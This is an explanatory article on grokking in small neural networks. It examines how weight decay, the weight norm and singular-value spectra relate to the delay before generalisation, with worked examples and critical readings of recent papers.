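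Test accuracy can remain poor at this halfway point. On an unseen pair, the rule favours the right answer by 5, but the memorising part adds arbitrary scores that may be just as large. In Nanda and colleagues' run, keeping only the five frequencies improved accuracy during training, which indicates that the network had a working rule before it discarded the memorised answers that interfered with that rule.

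### Fitting against decay

Weight decay alone would shrink the norm much faster than it fell in this run. At these settings, it would halve the norm every 693 steps and the sum of squares every 347. Over the 8,000 steps of circuit formation, the norm would shrink to about a three-thousandth of its starting value. The network still fitted its training data at the end, so the gradient must have been counteracting the decay.

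For ordinary gradient descent with small steps, the balance is

change in squared norm per step ≈ −2η × (λ × squared norm + w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and gᵢ is the gradient's entry for weight wᵢ. When larger weights would lower the loss, the sum of the products wᵢgᵢ is negative and offsets the decay. AdamW rescales the gradient, which changes the size of the push but not the principle. A slow decline in the norm therefore records the difference between two forces, and a plot of the norm cannot show which of them has changed.

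If the gradient stopped supporting the memorising weights, the norm would drop steeply, as it does during cleanup. With only weight decay acting on it, a weight would shrink to 1 per cent of its size in about 4,600 steps, the length of the cleanup phase. Nanda and colleagues give a similar qualitative explanation: once the waves solve the task at a lower norm, weight decay pushes the network to drop the memorised solution.

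Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. In a typical run with no decay, excluded loss did not rise either, so the wave mechanism apparently never formed. Grokking took about 20,000 epochs at a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at 1, and 3,000 at 3. The figures for 0.3 and 3 are swapped here because the order printed in the paper contradicts its statement that weaker decay slows grokking. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also led to grokking in all three seeds at rates of 20 and 50 per cent, so weight decay is not the only pressure that can move a network from memorising to generalising.

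### Fast fitting and slow norm reduction

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analyse the two forces for a broad class of losses. They treat training as continuous movement:

rate of change of the weights = −gradient − λ × weights

When λ is very small, weight decay hardly matters at first. The weights follow the path they would take without it and arrive at a surface of solutions where the gradient is zero. At a time of order 1/λ, weight decay becomes the main influence. If it pulls the weights off the surface, the loss rises and the gradient pushes them back. Only the part of the pull that runs along the surface has a lasting effect, so the weights slide slowly towards solutions with a smaller norm.

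*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) makes a similar argument and illustrates it with a model with only three weights. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and is trained on one example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any three weights that add up to 3 fit the example, and these solutions form a plane. Only (1, 1, 1) gives the correct sum for every input, and it is also the point on the plane with the smallest norm. From every starting point tried, the weights moved quickly to the plane and then directly towards (1, 1, 1).

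We can calculate the whole rise and fall for this model. The weights start at (2, −1, −1) and are trained by gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01. The product of the learning rate and weight decay is 0.001, as in the modular addition run.

| Step | Squared norm | Prediction for 1 + 1 + 1 (training) | Prediction for 0 + 1 + 2 (unseen) |
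|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| 15 | 8.78 | 2.98 | 0.02 |
| 693 | 4.48 | 2.99 | 1.49 |
| 1,386 | 3.35 | 2.99 | 2.24 |
| 2,000 | 3.09 | 2.99 | 2.58 |

Fitting adds almost 1 to each weight within 15 steps, which raises the squared norm to its peak. Weight decay then halves the differences between the weights every 693 steps, while the loss keeps their sum close to 3. The prediction for 0 + 1 + 2 improves smoothly, but success looks sudden if we round predictions to whole numbers, because the rounded answer first becomes correct at about step 1,811. By then the squared norm has completed 97 per cent of its fall.

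Boursier and colleagues caution that their theorem describes the path of the weights but does not guarantee that the solution with a smaller norm will do better on unseen data. The theorem holds in the limit of very small weight decay and requires the weights to stay bounded when there is no decay. This excludes classification problems that the network can solve perfectly, because the weights would keep growing. The theorem therefore does not formally cover modular addition, where the network chooses one of 113 answers. The team tested the mechanism on artificial regression tasks, where the network predicts a number.

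### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for how long the slow phase lasts. The work is a preprint by a group of four, three of them at a research studio in Hanoi and one at the Banking Academy of Vietnam. Their formula is

delay ≈ 1/(η × λ) × ln(V_mem / V_post), up to a constant factor

where V_mem is the squared norm when the network has memorised its training data and V_post is the squared norm after it generalises. If η × λ is 0.001 and the squared norm has to fall to a quarter, the delay is about 1,000 × ln 4, or 1,386 steps. A fall to a quarter in the squared norm is a halving of the norm, which takes only 693 steps under pure decay. The proof uses a looser rate for the squared norm than the exact one, which accounts for the factor of two. Because of the unknown constant, the formula gives a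 timescale rather than a precise forecast.

The derivation assumes that the network can fit its training data perfectly, that its output depends roughly linearly on its weights near such a fit, and that the memorising solution has the larger norm. It also assumes that the gradient is zero on every perfect fit. But if weight decay acted alone, it would shrink all the weights by the same proportion and soon spoil the fit. Boursier and colleagues handle this better, because in their account the gradient keeps returning the weights to the surface of solutions.

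Truong and colleagues tested the formula in 293 training runs: 258 on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. Their transformer was about the same size as Nanda's, but they trained it on half of all pairs in batches of 512. In ten runs with a modulus of 97, they fitted the squared norm after memorisation with an exponential curve that levels off at a constant. The fit had an R² of 0.999, meaning the curve accounted for 99.9% of the variation. The fitted rate was 0.0014 per step, slower than the 0.002 that weight decay alone would produce, as expected if the gradient was opposing the decay. Truong and colleagues describe the rate as faster than weight decay because it exceeds η × λ, which is 0.001, but weight decay shrinks a squared norm at twice that rate.

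The main predictions also come with high fit statistics, but the averages behind them fit the formula less well.

| Prediction | Reported fit | Averages behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking time is inversely proportional to weight decay | R² = 0.97 | Ten times the decay cut the time sixfold, from 12,700 to 2,100 steps |
| Grokking time is inversely proportional to learning rate | R² = 0.92 | A twentieth of the learning rate made the time about 120 times as long, from 840 to 100,350 steps |
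| Delay is proportional to the log of the norm ratio | Correlation of 0.91 | From the largest modulus to the smallest, the log ratio was 1.7 times as large and the delay 3.6 times as long |

The formula requires the two quantities to be proportional, but a high correlation shows only that they rise together. The line fitted to the learning rates gives a negative grokking time at the highest rate. Truong and colleagues attribute the departures from proportionality to changes in the norms and to noise. The sixfold drop in grokking time in the weight decay experiment is hard to compare with the formula, because grokking time includes the steps before memorisation, which the formula does not cover. The log ratio was 1.94 at the weakest decay that led to grokking and 2.28 at a decay of 1, so the formula predicts that the delay after memorisation falls by a factor of about 8.5. The averages in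 the paper imply that it fell about twelvefold, from roughly 12,100 steps to 990.

The formula works less well for multiplication. At a modulus of 97, the average delay was 3,320 steps, compared with 950 for addition. The paper attributes the longer delay to the larger norm of the memorising solution, but the log ratio was only about 20 per cent larger, so most of the difference must come from something else.

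The formula is better at separating tasks with a delay from tasks without one. In the parity runs, the networks learned the training data and the general rule at about the same time, and the squared norm ended 64 to 97 per cent higher than at memorisation. Without a fall in the norm, the theory predicts no delay. Whether a delay occurs also depends on the set-up, since Merrill and colleagues' networks did grok parity when trained on a fixed set of 1,000 examples.

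Under one of the paper's theorems, a delay requires the memorising solution to have a larger norm than the generalising one. The runs with a weight decay of 2 are hard to reconcile with this, because three of the ten seeds still grokked, after 43,667 steps on average, even though the average squared norm was 599 at memorisation and 602 afterwards. The theorem could still hold if the norm was larger at memorisation in those three runs and the averages hide the difference.

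Truong and colleagues also used the formula to forecast the delay soon after memorisation, based on the norm's first 100 steps of decline. Over 60 seeds with identical settings, the average error was 34.6 per cent, and 57 of the forecasts were too long. The true delays varied by only about 19 per cent between seeds, so the average delay from a few earlier runs could have been a better forecast.

A falling norm does not by itself show that a network is about to generalise. When the group replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent at the same settings, weight decay overwhelmed learning, so the squared norm fell almost to zero and the networks never memorised their training data. With AdamW and a weight decay of 0.01, the squared norm fell from about 14,700 to 11,900 without any grokking in 15,000 steps.

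Nanda's run is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Circuit formation lasted 8,000 steps at η × λ = 0.001. If the constant factor is 1, the squared norm would have to fall by a factor of about 3,000, but the average ratios in Truong and colleagues' addition runs were between 7.5 and 28.5. The constant probably depends on the amount of training data. Nanda and colleagues used 30 per cent of the pairs instead of half, and in their experiments models trained on less data grokked more slowly.

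*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives a delay of order 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay, from a different mechanism: the growth of the network's ability to learn one particular pattern once it has nearly fitted the training data. The time this ability takes to reach the level needed for unseen data is 1/(2λ) multiplied by an integral that increases with λ. Stronger decay should therefore shorten the delay by less than an inverse law predicts, whereas the delay in Truong and colleagues' weight decay experiment fell by more. Since two different mechanisms lead to a roughly inverse dependence on weight decay, that dependence is not proof that the falling norm causes generalisation.

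## Whether the weight norm causes the delay or only accompanies it

A falling weight norm could make a network generalise, or it could be a side effect of something else that does. An ordinary training curve looks the same either way, so researchers have set the norm directly or trained networks to generalise without the norm falling. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2023) makes the main case that the norm is a cause.

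### An L-shaped and a U-shaped loss

Liu and colleagues trained networks at a fixed weight norm by rescaling the weights after every step. Training could then change the signs and relative sizes of the weights, but not their overall size. They repeated this at many norms and plotted training and test loss against the norm. The training loss curve is shaped like an L, because the loss is high when the weights are too small to fit the data and stays near zero at every larger norm. The test loss curve is shaped like a U, with its lowest point in a middle range called the Goldilocks zone. Above this range, many settings of the weights fit the training data but do badly on unseen data.

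The gap between the two curves would explain the delay. A network that starts with too large a norm quickly finds nearby weights that fit its training data. The gradient then almost vanishes, and only weight decay is left to bring the norm down to the favoured range. The time this takes is roughly

steps ≈ ln(starting norm / favoured norm) / (η × λ)

with η the learning rate and λ the weight decay, as before. If the starting norm is twice the favoured one and η × λ is only 0.00001, the wait is about 70,000 steps.

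To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another network of the same shape from 100 examples. When the trained network started at twice the usual weight norm, it never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a decay of 0.03, and generalised sooner with a decay of 1. When it started at half the usual norm, it generalised quickly at all three settings. Weight decay did not affect how soon the large-norm network fitted its training data, but the time it took to generalise was inversely proportional to the decay.

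A large starting norm also produced grokking on tasks that normally show none. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the team trained a network with enlarged initial weights on 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, and test accuracy improved long after the network had fitted those images. On 1,000 film reviews from the IMDb website, a network that started at six times the usual norm fitted its data within about 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000, though less sharply. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, a network that started at three times the usual norm showed a sharp fall in test loss at around step 10,000, even without weight decay. The team infers that some implicit regularisation, a bias in the training process, took the place of weight decay.

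They also removed grokking by starting Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network at 0.8 times its usual norm and holding it there. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. This is stronger evidence than a falling norm in an ordinary run, because the experimenters controlled the norm. But it does not show what would happen at a higher fixed norm with much more training. A high test loss on the right side of the U could mean that a network cannot generalise at that norm, or only that training stopped too soon.

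Even in *Omnigrok*, the norm is only part of the explanation. Networks trained on modular addition grok from an ordinary starting norm, which the paper attributes to how they represent numbers. If the representations are random, the later layers have to learn each pair of numbers separately, which takes large weights. Representations that follow the order of the numbers leave far fewer cases to learn, so a smaller norm is enough. A starting norm that suits random representations is therefore too large for ordered ones.

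### Networks that generalise while the norm grows

Several research groups have trained networks that grok while their L2 norm rises, so grokking does not require the norm to fall. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a small network on addition modulo 97 with a penalty on the L2 norm, the L1 norm or the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). All three penalties led to grokking, with a longer delay when the penalty was weaker. Under the L1 penalty, the L2 norm grew while the network generalised.

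A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the only training example requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, and the true rule is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1.

| Solution | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.8), the smallest L2 norm that fits | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| (0, 1), the true rule | 1 | 1 |

An L1 penalty moves the model from the first solution, which fits the training example but is wrong, to the second, which follows the rule. The L2 norm therefore rises by 12 per cent as the model learns the rule. Weight decay would keep the model at the first solution.

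Notsawo and colleagues studied a larger version of this problem, in which the model had to find 100 unknown numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 30 measurements. With a small L1 penalty, the model fitted the measurements early and found the right numbers much later. With weight decay alone and large initial weights, the error on the unknown numbers dropped abruptly as the L2 norm fell, but the error levelled off before the model had found them. A sharp fall in the norm can therefore coincide with a sharp fall in test error even when the model never learns the rule.

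They also proved that, under certain conditions, the slow phase lasts for a time proportional to 1/(η × β), where β is the strength of whichever penalty is used. An inverse relation between penalty strength and delay can therefore arise with penalties other than the L2 norm, as long as they favour a property that the general rule has.

Some growth in the norm has little to do with learning. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied networks trained without weight decay. After memorisation, such a network can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its logits, which leaves its answers unchanged. In a network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c to the power L. The updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights. In the output layers, their cosine similarity with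 that direction reached 0.9 (1 is perfect alignment).

This growth can end training before the network generalises. The usual loss sums the exponentials of all the logits, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds away any term smaller than about a ten-millionth of the total. Once the right answer's logit leads by about 17, the wrong answers' terms are too small to change the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the right answer.

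Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked three common tasks without weight decay, while their weight norms increased substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of the gradient that points along the current weights. One network trained this way reached 100 per cent test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting.

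The first experiment shows that grokking does not require a falling norm. The second is compatible with the account in *Omnigrok*, because removing that part of the gradient also removes most of what makes the norm grow.

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, deliberately made the norm grow. He trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images, with eight times the usual initial weight scale and a weight decay of 0.01. In the ordinary version, the norm fell as the network generalised. He then added a small reward for large weights to the loss, equal to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the sum of squared weights. The network still grokked, but its norm kept rising. A reward this small can outweigh the weight decay once the gradient from the data has almost vanished, because AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size.

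Golechha's workshop paper is sometimes cited for more than it shows. The norm rose only in the modified MNIST run, for which he searched manually for a suitable reward, and it fell in his IMDb experiment. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* describes his result as grokking without weight decay, although his settings include some weight decay. He also goes too far in concluding that weight norms are not the causal explanation of grokking. Grokking with a rising norm shows that a falling norm is not required, but the norm could still affect how long grokking takes.

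Golechha proposes three alternative measures:

- Activation sparsity is the share of neuron outputs below a threshold. In his runs it levelled off just before the network generalised.
- Absolute weight entropy is −Σ|w| ln|w|, summed over a layer's weights. It fell sharply during generalisation whether the norm was rising or falling.
- Approximate local circuit complexity is how much the network's output probabilities change when the experimenter sets a random 10 per cent of the weights to zero. A low value means that the network is robust to the damage.

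Weight entropy depends partly on the weight norm. Each weight's contribution is largest when its absolute value is about 0.37 and declines on either side. Shrinking or enlarging every weight can therefore lower the total, even if nothing else changes. Golechha's plots do not separate this effect from a change in how the weights are distributed, and he does not test how early any of the three measures would give a warning.

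The norm may also not be enough to explain the delay. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) compared networks that started with equal norms but different connections. They took a network that had already generalised, kept only the connections that mattered, reset those to their initial weights, and trained the resulting sparse network. For comparison, they scaled down the initial weights of two full networks, one to match the sparse network's L1 norm and the other to match its L2 norm. The sparse network generalised much faster than both.

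The comparison shows that structure matters, but the sparse network had an unusual advantage because its connections came from a finished solution. The three networks' norms also matched only at the start of training.

### Holding the norm at a chosen value

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a June 2026 preprint from the group behind the norm-separation law, tests the effect of holding the norm at a chosen value after memorisation. The researchers first trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 59 without fixing the norm, using a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. They defined grokking as reaching 90 per cent test accuracy. As they varied the share of pairs in the training set from 30 to 65 per cent, the norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4, with a standard deviation of 1 to 2 per cent of the mean.

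The learning rate affected the norm at grokking even less. At a weight decay of 3, varying the learning rate tenfold changed the time to grok sevenfold, but the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. That norm did depend on weight decay, falling from about 63 at a decay of 0.3 to 55 at 1 and 49 at 3, and it was larger for larger moduli. For any one task and weight decay, though, the network appears to grok only once its norm falls to a threshold.

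To test this, the researchers clamped the norm. From a fixed step after memorisation, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every update to keep the total norm at a chosen multiple of its value at grokking in free training. Clamped and free runs shared the same initial weights, data and early training. The table gives the median number of steps to grok over 16 seeds. The last column is for a one-layer transformer without normalisation layers.

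| Held norm (free-training value = 1) | Two-layer network, learning rate 0.001 | Two-layer network, learning rate 0.008 | Attention network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | – | – | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 | – |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so the free-training value is not a threshold. At 1.30 times that value and a learning rate of 0.001, no two-layer network grokked within 20,000 steps, and the researchers had earlier concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. But most of these networks grokked when training continued to 30,000 steps. Some of the high test losses on the right side of the U in *Omnigrok* could likewise come from networks that needed more time.

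Rescaling after every step does not by itself cause the delay. When the researchers rescaled just as often at a multiple of 1.00, the networks grokked at about the same time as in free training.

Between 0.85 and 1.15, the time to grok grows exponentially with the held norm:

time to grok ∝ e^(α × ρ)

where ρ is the multiple of the free-training norm and α is the rate of growth. The researchers repeated the experiment with moduli of 41, 53, 59 and 71. A single exponent of about 7.5 fitted all four with an R² of 0.996. With this exponent, holding the norm 15 per cent higher makes grokking take about three times as long.

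The R² is less impressive than it looks, because the fit uses five parameters (a shared exponent and an offset for each modulus) to describe twelve median times. When each modulus is fitted separately, the exponent falls steadily from 7.92 at the smallest modulus to 7.07 at the largest, which the paper attributes to variation between seeds. A finer sweep at modulus 59 is better evidence that the growth is exponential, because the times at nine norms, from 0.85 to 1.25 times the free-training value, lie close to an exponential curve with an exponent of 7.64.

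The formula fails at both ends of the range. At 1.30 times the free-training norm, networks grokked in 39 per cent of the predicted time at modulus 41 and 71 per cent at modulus 59. The researchers also tried a modulus of 31 but left it out of the fit, because networks held at 0.85 times the free-training norm memorised their training data and then did not grok within the time allowed. Although larger norms slow learning, a norm can evidently also be too small for a network to learn the general rule.

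Smaller steps relative to the weights can account for only a small part of the delay. An update of a given size changes the direction of the weights less when their norm is larger. But going from 0.85 to 1.30 makes each step only about a third smaller relative to the weights, while the time to grok grows nineteenfold. Even an eightfold change in the learning rate alters that time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

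The clamp also removes nearly all the effect of weight decay, because the rescaling immediately restores the norm that decay reduces. It also cancels any growth that only enlarges the logits, much as Prieto and colleagues' modified gradient does. The clamped networks therefore grokked by changing the direction of their weights.

A larger norm could slow that change by increasing the right answer's lead on the training data, since the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially as the lead grows. AdamW's rescaling of the gradient would offset part of this effect. The paper does not explain the exponent, which is twice as large for the attention network, at about 15.

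Under the norm-separation law, a network generalises once its norm has shrunk far enough, but the clamped networks generalised without any shrinkage. The preprint treats the two laws as complementary, one for free training and the other for a fixed norm. If a network can generalise at its current norm given enough time, though, the fall in the norm during free training speeds up learning that could have happened without it.

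One of the paper's stronger claims, that no weight decay can reproduce the slow, high-norm clamped runs, lacks a needed control. The researchers compared the clamped networks with free runs at weight decays from 1 to 8. Clamping the norm low gave the same combinations of norm and time as stronger weight decay, so they do not claim a separate effect from clamping low.

Yet their free runs at a weight decay of 0.3 had a norm of about 63 at grokking, the same as networks clamped at 1.15. If the time to grok is inversely proportional to weight decay, those runs would have taken about 13,600 steps, close to the clamped networks' 13,426. The agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that networks with weak weight decay could grok slowly because their norm stays high. This would support the norm as a cause of the delay and weaken the claim that the clamp reaches states that weight decay cannot.

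### Why a single rescaling washes out

The norm has a large effect on the delay only when the researchers hold it in place. When they rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the free-training norm, and then let training continue normally, the median time to grok stayed within about 15 per cent of the median for undisturbed runs. Holding the norm between 0.90 and 1.15 changed the time by a factor of 7.3.

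A single rescaling leaves the direction of the weights unchanged, and the norm soon recovers. With η × λ = 0.001, weight decay alone removes a 30 per cent excess in about 260 steps, a small part of a run that groks after 4,000 steps. If the rescaling makes the norm too small, the logits shrink, the training loss rises, and the gradient makes the weights grow again.

This is compatible with *Omnigrok*, where a large initial norm did cause a long delay. A starting norm matters when the network keeps it for much of the run, and how quickly the network loses any excess depends on weight decay. At Golechha's settings, η × λ is 0.00001, so weight decay alone would need about 26,000 steps to remove the same 30 per cent excess.

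It also weakens the inference from Minegishi and colleagues' experiment. Their networks started with equal norms, but the norms were free to diverge afterwards, so the sparse network's faster learning could be due to later differences in the norm as well as to its good connections. The sparse network may well still learn faster than a full network held at the same norm throughout, but the experiment did not test this.

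### When the norm does not set the scale of the output

In a network without normalisation layers, larger weights generally produce larger logits. Normalisation layers remove this effect for the weights just before them, so the total norm can change without changing the network's outputs much.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* tests this on a one-layer attention network with normalisation layers. Across different amounts of training data, the total norm at grokking was no longer nearly constant, with a standard deviation of 15 to 17 per cent of its mean. The final matrix comes after the last normalisation layer and converts the network's internal values into logits. Its norm varied by only 3 to 5 per cent. Holding this norm above its usual value delayed grokking by at most a factor of two, and doing the same to an earlier group of weights had a similar effect. When the researchers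 removed the normalisation layers, the exponential delay appeared, as in the table's last column.

In a network with normalisation layers, the total weight norm is a poor predictor of how much longer the network will take to grok. The norm of the final matrix is a better predictor, but no single group of weights strongly controlled the timing.

The results for sparse parity were mixed, even though the network had no normalisation layers. Varying the learning rate fourfold changed the time to grok about fourfold but the norm at grokking by only about 3 per cent. However, the norm at grokking changed with the amount of training data, unlike in modular addition. Clamping the norm above or below its usual value gave the same combinations of norm and time as weaker or stronger weight decay.

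The researchers suggest, but did not test, that parity has many general solutions with a wide range of norms, while modular addition has close to a single solution, at a particular scale. The contrast between the two tasks is also uncertain, because they compared the modular addition networks only with free runs at a weight decay of 1 or more.

In small networks whose weight norm sets the scale of the output, the clamp gives good evidence that the norm can control the speed of grokking without acting as a threshold. Some networks generalise while their norm rises, which is consistent with this result because the clamp shows no particular norm that grokking requires. The result does not establish that the norm determines what a network learns, or that the effect exists in large models, which usually have normalisation layers. The evidence comes from a single preprint, by a group whose earlier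 theory gives the norm a central role.

### Changing weight decay for 500 steps

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, varied weight decay at different stages of the plateau instead of holding the norm fixed. They saved the full training state every 25 steps, restarted from each saved state, raised or lowered weight decay by up to 0.25 for 500 steps, and then restored its original value. Any change in when the model generalised was therefore caused by that intervention. They produced 239,260 altered runs from 70 original runs on three tasks.

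Their main task was to decide whether two whole numbers from 0 to 47 are both odd or both even. In one example, the network fitted its training data by step 375 and reached 95 per cent test accuracy at about step 9,600. Interventions before about step 5,000 shifted that time unpredictably. From roughly step 5,000 to 5,500 onwards, the network consistently generalised sooner the more the researchers raised weight decay, and later the more they lowered it. Test accuracy was still no better than chance when this pattern emerged.

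Across 30 runs of this task, the average weight norm stayed within about 4 per cent of its value at memorisation throughout the plateau, and its small movements were almost uncorrelated with the emergence of the consistent order (median rank correlation −0.03). In four runs that Lin and Wang examined more closely, the L2 norm of weight movement levelled off early, and their version of restricted loss began to fall only about 50 steps before test loss did.

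Weight decay was still active while the norm was flat, but the gradient was offsetting it. At the task's learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 5, decay alone would halve the norm every 139 steps. The interventions may also have acted partly through the norm. An extra decay of 0.25 for 500 steps would shrink the weights by about 12 per cent if the gradient did not respond. The comparison with the norm does not rule this out, because it used only the undisturbed runs.

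Lin and Wang also compared the altered and original networks by measuring the test loss at points along a straight line between their weights at 95 per cent test accuracy. After early interventions, the loss often rose steeply between the two networks, a sign that they had reached separate solutions. After later ones, the rise almost disappeared, but the interventions still changed when the network generalised. By then, weight decay seems to have affected mainly how fast the network moved through a connected region of solutions, which fits Boursier and colleagues' account of slow movement along a surface where the training loss stays low.

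The choice of runs limits how far the main result applies. On the odd-or-even task, only 105 of 1,000 runs had a long enough plateau, a sharp enough transition and high enough final accuracy, and the researchers analysed the first 30. On sparse parity, 24 of 508 runs met similar criteria. On modular addition, they used 16 seeds without selection and found the same consistent order before generalisation. But the norm also fell before then on that task, so the clearest case of a hidden change with a flat norm comes from heavily selected runs.

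## How spectral norms and singular values register new structure

When learning makes small changes to weights throughout a matrix, no single weight stands out and the total norm may barely change. Singular values can sometimes show this kind of learning because they describe what the matrix does to whole vectors.

Each singular value of a weight matrix is the factor by which the matrix stretches inputs along one direction. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, which limits how much a layer's output can change when its input changes. If two inputs are a distance d apart, multiplying them by the matrix gives results at most d times the spectral norm apart.

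The L2 norm instead describes an average. For a matrix with N columns, the L2 norm divided by √N is the root-mean-square stretch of a random vector of length 1. The inputs to a trained layer are far from random, so the layer can respond strongly to one important pattern while its average stretch barely changes.

### A learned direction among random weights

Training often starts from an N-by-N matrix of random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/N. Such a matrix sends a typical vector of length 1 to one of length about 1. In a few directions, the random entries happen to reinforce one another and stretch vectors more. For large N, the greatest stretch, which is the spectral norm, is close to 2.

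Suppose training adds one learned direction to this matrix:

W = A + s × u × vᵀ

Here u and v are vectors of length 1 that have nothing to do with the random entries. The added part measures how much of v is in the input and puts s times that amount of u into the output. We can find the new spectral norm for s = 3 in three steps:

1. Feed in v. The learned part outputs 3u, and the random part adds a vector of length about 1 that is nearly perpendicular to u. The output has length √(9 + 1), or 3.16.
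2. Tilt the input slightly towards Aᵀu, the direction from which the random part contributes most to u. The best tilt raises the stretch to √11, or 3.32.
3. Keep making smaller corrections of this kind. The stretch approaches 3 + 1/3, or 3.33.

When s is above 1, the limit of the spectral norm is s + 1/s. When s is below 1, even the best tilt gives a stretch no greater than the 2 that the random part produces in other directions, so the spectral norm stays at 2. The table gives the values for N = 1,000. Its last column is the squared overlap between the top singular direction and the learned one, which is 1 − 1/s² when s is above 1 and would equal 1 if the two directions coincided.

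| Learned strength s | Spectral norm | L2 norm | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 31.62 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 31.63 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 31.64 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 31.65 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 31.69 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 31.76 | 0.89 |

When s reaches 3, the spectral norm has risen by two thirds and the L2 norm by less than half a per cent. But the spectral norm does not change while s grows from 0 to 1. If s grew by 0.01 per step, a plot of the spectral norm would be flat for 100 steps and then turn upwards, even though the network was learning at the same rate throughout.

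Mathematicians call the threshold the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Like a phase transition in physics, it is sharp only in the limit of large N, and even then only the spectrum changes sharply, not the amount learned.

Subtracting the initial weights removes much of the problem. In this example, the change in the weights is s × u × vᵀ, so its spectral norm equals s from the first step. In real training, batch noise also moves the weights and creates its own threshold, which is lower than the one from the initial weights as long as the noise is smaller than those weights.

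### The threshold during training

In the example, the random part stays fixed. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, analyse what happens when training shrinks the random part as it builds up the learned one. Their exact results are for a linear network, one that only multiplies its input by a matrix, trained on unlimited data to imitate a target matrix with a single direction. After t steps at learning rate η, the weights are

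W = (1 − η)ᵗ × initial weights + [1 − (1 − η)ᵗ] × target

With a square matrix, the same random start as before and a learning rate of 0.01, their formulas give the following values.

| Step | Largest singular value of the random part | Learned strength | Spectral norm | Loss as a share of its initial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 35 | 1.41 | 0.30 | 1.41 | 49% |
| 69 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 25% |
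| 122 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 9% |
| 230 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1% |

The learned direction separates from the random part at step 69, but the spectral norm keeps falling until about step 122. Someone who waited for it to rise would notice the new structure more than 50 steps late. The gap between the two largest singular values is a better guide because it starts to widen at step 69, even though both values are falling.

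The loss also does not change abruptly when the direction emerges. It falls smoothly throughout, and three quarters of the fall is over by step 69. The spectrum can therefore cross the threshold without any abrupt change in performance.

In this linear model, the learned direction always emerges eventually if the learning rate is below 1. Larger initial weights delay it, and tripling them doubles the number of steps it takes from 69 to 138.

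The evidence for other networks is less complete. For networks with nonlinear activation functions, Park and colleagues derive the threshold only for the first update. If the network has several layers, they derive it only for the first layer. In simulations of single-layer networks, the boundaries calculated for the first update still roughly separated successful from unsuccessful settings after 75 steps.

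They also trained a network with one hidden layer to predict people's ages from photographs, using many combinations of learning rate and initial weight size. Test error was low only in a limited region of these combinations. Networks trained in that region from different seeds came to share the same leading singular directions, but at one of the settings with poor test error, the directions overlapped no more than random ones would. This comparison can be made without test data but requires several runs.

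At somewhat larger learning rates, the networks also shared a leading direction, but it matched the main pattern of variation among the photographs and had little to do with age. A singular value can therefore stand out because of patterns in the inputs, even if the network has learned nothing useful about the task. These experiments test which settings lead to successful training, and do not show that a new singular value predicts a sudden improvement.

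The picture of a few learned directions emerging from an unchanged random mass, called the bulk, also has limits. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) found in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* that it does fit image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In networks of very different widths, a few singular values left the bulk after thousands of steps while the rest stayed in place.

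It did not fit a network trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, or language models trained on 4 billion tokens, where training reshaped the bulk itself. The researchers suspect this happened because of the number of possible outputs. Their language models chose among about 50,000 tokens but had internal layers with widths such as 768, so the training signal could change a matrix in a large share of its directions at once. The largest singular value then describes only a small part of the change. The researchers reproduced this reshaping in a simplified linear model, but only for a single training step.

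### Fitting the data without changing the spectrum

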